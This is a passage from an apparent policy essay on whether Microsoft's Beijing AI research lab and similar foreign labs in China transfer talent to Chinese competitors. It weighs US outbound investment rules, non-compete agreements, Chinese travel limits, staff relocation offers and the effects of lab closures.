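The smallest LLaMA model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took roughly 4 × 10²² operations, less than half the amount that requires notification. ResNet used thousands of times less computation. An American company could open a lab in Beijing and train people on research of that kind without notifying the Treasury.

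Under US Treasury's *Excepted transaction*, a company may also keep supporting restricted work that its foreign subsidiary was doing before January 2, 2025. Microsoft's lab opened in 1998, so its established research can probably continue, but a new line of restricted work would not qualify.

The rules may soon become much stricter. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed banning investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, whatever its size or purpose, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). (The proposal uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".) *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial ones, such as buying shares on a stock market. A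 research lab would easily exceed that minimum. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for this administration.

The public can comment on the proposal until December 7, and Congress has required the Treasury to issue new rules by March 13, 2027. The current rules apply until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. If the Treasury adopts the proposal largely unchanged, American companies will find it very hard to open new AI labs in China. The effect on Microsoft will depend more on whether the final version keeps the exception for work a subsidiary was already doing.

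Neither version applies when an engineer leaves Microsoft for ByteDance, because nobody has made an investment. The Treasury also wrote that its current rules do not broadly stop Americans from holding executive jobs at foreign companies, provided they stay out of prohibited deals. The rules produced about 100 notifications in their first 21 months, from parties including venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and entrepreneurs (US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026)). This suggests the rules have affected investors much more than research labs.

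### Non-compete agreements

A company can try to prevent the move itself with a non-compete agreement. The best-known test of whether these agreements work comes from Michigan, which had long refused to enforce them until a 1985 antitrust law repealed the ban, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still refused to enforce non-competes.

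After the change, Michigan's inventors switched employers about 8 percent less often than the comparison predicted. The drop was larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow field and for those whose skills were most useful to their current employer. Because the legislature seems to have made the change by accident, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of states would be. But it concerns American inventors of the 1980s, many of them in or near the car industry.

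An 8 percent reduction would make little difference to an overseas lab. In a lab of 200 staff who stay for four years on average, it would lower annual departures from 50 to 46. Non-competes can also drive people away. In a later study, Marx, Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's change led some inventors to move to states that did not enforce the agreements, and that the most productive inventors were especially likely to leave.

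Chinese law allows non-competes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know a company's secrets. The restrictions can last up to two years, during which the employer has to pay the former employee. If the contract does not set an amount, courts generally use 30 percent of the person's previous pay. If Microsoft restricted all 50 people who left such a lab each year for the full two years, it would be paying 100 people at any time, which would cost about 15 percent of the lab's payroll. Microsoft could afford that, and would probably restrict only the few people who knew the most.

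Interns are a bigger gap in non-compete coverage, because Chinese labour law generally does not treat students on internships as employees, and interns make up roughly three quarters of MSRA's alumni. A non-compete also wouldn't stop a researcher from becoming a professor or joining a company in a different business. In the auction model, those companies are already the most likely to win a worker from a multinational.

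A two-year non-compete can protect a company's plans for its next model quite well, because two years is a long time in AI. But a researcher's judgement about experiments will still be useful when the agreement ends.

### China's limits on travel

Chinese officials, for their part, worry that their own researchers will take knowledge abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's owner was holding their passports.

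Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither concerned staff at a foreign company's lab. But China's exit law already allows the government to stop citizens from leaving if it decides their departure could harm national security or interests. A company that plans to move its Chinese researchers only in an emergency therefore risks being unable to move them, because the emergency itself might lead the government to keep them in the country.

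Even without a formal ban, travel limits could discourage people from accepting a transfer. An engineer who moves to Seattle may worry that she won't be able to leave China again after visiting her parents.

### Microsoft's offer to move staff

In May 2024, Microsoft offered to relocate 700 to 800 people, many more than it had earlier transferred to Vancouver. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Asks Some Staff In China To Relocate* puts the relevant engineering workforce at about 7,000, so the offer went to roughly one engineer in ten.

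Most of these people worked on cloud computing and machine learning, and the reports do not say how many, if any, worked at the research lab. They had less than a month to decide, and one told a Chinese newspaper that "everyone is confused", according to CNN's *Microsoft asks some employees in China to move to other countries*. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that Microsoft told China Daily that those who preferred to stay could keep their jobs. The offer therefore did not immediately put anyone on the Chinese job market.

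Microsoft may also have asked its engineers to move less to protect know-how than because American controls were making their work harder to do in China. Feng and Pan, in *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas amid rising US-China tensions*, cite a source who said the company had stopped hiring in China. By October 2025 it was advertising jobs there again, so any freeze was partial or temporary.

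Microsoft has not published how many people accepted its offer. China Money Network reported that engineers refused to leave, and Techcouver reported that researchers applied for Canadian visas, but neither gave a count. Without the acceptance rate, we can't tell whether the offer mostly kept talent inside Microsoft or mostly prompted people to look for other jobs.

Researchers who agree to relocate will probably stay, since most of the Chinese-educated researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's American sample did. But those researchers had already chosen to live in the United States, so people who move because their employer asks them to may be more likely to return.

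### The labs that closed

IBM has withdrawn from research in China more completely than Microsoft. It closed its China Research Lab in 2021 and later its China Development Lab and China Systems Lab, as a former employee recounts in the South China Morning Post's *The US and China must avoid dropping a 'Silicon Curtain'*. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Amazon to Shut Down Shanghai AI Lab Amid Strategic Shift* (2025), the last closures, in August 2024, affected more than 1,700 people, and IBM shifted many of the jobs to India.

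Unlike Microsoft, which had offered to relocate employees, IBM largely moved the jobs. Engineers in India will now get the experience that IBM once gave engineers in China, but the engineers it had already trained in China were free to work for anyone. Many of them had probably worked on servers and business software, which concern critics less than AI research does.

Amazon's Shanghai lab was much smaller. Minjie Wang, the scientist who announced its closure in 2025, blamed "strategic adjustments" between China and the United States. TechNode reports that Amazon confirmed staff cuts but did not directly confirm the closure. Amazon's cloud business was also growing more slowly at the time, so politics may not have been the only reason.

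The summary attached to Caixin's article credits the lab with more than 100 papers and nearly $1 billion in revenue for Amazon's online shops. The revenue figure seems to come from Wang's own account, and Amazon has not published a calculation of it. Customers might also have bought many of the same products without the lab's software. But even a tenth of that revenue would be a large return for a small team, and would mean that Amazon gave up a valuable source of research. Amazon kept what the team had already built, since software keeps working after the people who wrote it leave. Chinese companies can also use the lab's Deep Graph Library, because it is free.

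The lab's head, Zheng Zhang, was already a professor at NYU Shanghai, in the same city. Amazon never disclosed how many people worked for him, and nobody has published where they went.

Microsoft also closed a smaller lab in Shanghai, meant to help local companies use AI and connected devices. South China Morning Post reporters found it dark and empty, and people working nearby said it had closed in January or February 2025 (*Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai*). In June 2026 the company told staff at its Azure cloud business in Beijing and Shanghai that it was cutting their jobs. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026) puts the number at 200 to 400. Some could move to Canada, but those who did not would leave Azure on July 6 with severance pay.

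This was at least the company's third round of cuts in China in two years. Unlike the 2024 offer, it released trained engineers to local employers. Companies usually make such cuts to save money or comply with data rules, and have little reason to consider how much Chinese competitors will gain from the people they dismiss.

### Why Microsoft has stayed

Reuters found that at least 15 of Microsoft's branch offices and joint ventures in China closed in the five years to August 2026 (*Microsoft retreats in China*, AsiaOne, 2026). Five company sources described a strategy of retreat. One of them said Microsoft considered leaving the Chinese market entirely in 2023 because some executives thought it was taking too much political risk for too little profit.

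Microsoft stayed in China partly because it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies operating abroad, such as ByteDance. Two of the sources also said Microsoft believed it needed to be there to keep its access to China's world-class engineers. This is better evidence of the lab's value than Microsoft's public praise, because executives privately weighed access to those engineers against a real option to leave. But it comes from only two anonymous people, and they were talking about engineers across the whole company.

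The office closures are a poor measure of how much training Microsoft still does in China. The count of 15 may not distinguish sales branches from research sites, and the Beijing research lab stayed open throughout.

### What closing the Beijing lab would do

Closing a lab is likely to help local employers, at least at first, because the people it has trained become available to hire. The lab with 200 staff loses 50 of them each year. If Microsoft closed it and a fifth of the staff agreed to move abroad, the other 160 would need new jobs at once, which is more than three years' worth of ordinary departures. Chinese companies could also hire whole teams that were used to working together.

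After about three years, the closed lab would have released fewer people than an open one. It would also have stopped training hundreds of interns a year, so over a decade closure would greatly reduce the number of people with experience at Microsoft. Critics who care mainly about the long term could reasonably accept the short-term drawbacks.

But a lab also keeps talented people away from local companies while it employs them. If the lab closed, the 50 graduates it would have hired each year would probably go to ByteDance, Alibaba or a university, unless they moved abroad. Local employers would get them four years earlier, though without Microsoft's training. Whether China gained or lost would depend on how much better that training is than what Chinese employers now provide.

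That difference has probably shrunk a great deal since the lab's early years, so I think the case for closure is weaker now than it would have been 20 years ago. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody has tracked what the staff of a closed AI lab did next.

A company could close a lab gradually by ending hiring and letting people leave at their usual rate. A lab that loses a quarter of its staff each year would shrink from 200 people to about 63 in four years. Local employers would eventually get most of the people, but not all at once, and Microsoft would have time to persuade some of them to move. The best might leave first, though, because few ambitious researchers want to stay at a lab that is obviously shrinking.

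### Training people somewhere else

Microsoft can also keep hiring in Asia through its newer lab in Singapore. Microsoft Research says the lab spent its first year building ties with the government, universities and industry there. The lab's doctoral programme with the National University of Singapore gives students a long apprenticeship similar to MSRA's joint doctorates in Beijing.

For American critics, the advantage of a Singapore lab is that the local employers who hire its alumni will mostly be in a friendly country. The lab may also attract Chinese researchers who want to leave China but can't get an American visa or don't want to live so far from home. Unlike the Beijing lab, it can't recruit people who want to stay in China, and Singapore has far fewer graduates than China does.

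Training people in Singapore doesn't guarantee they will stay there either. A Chinese student who finishes a doctorate with Microsoft in Singapore can take a job in Beijing the following week, and American export law wouldn't restrict the move unless she took controlled technology with her.
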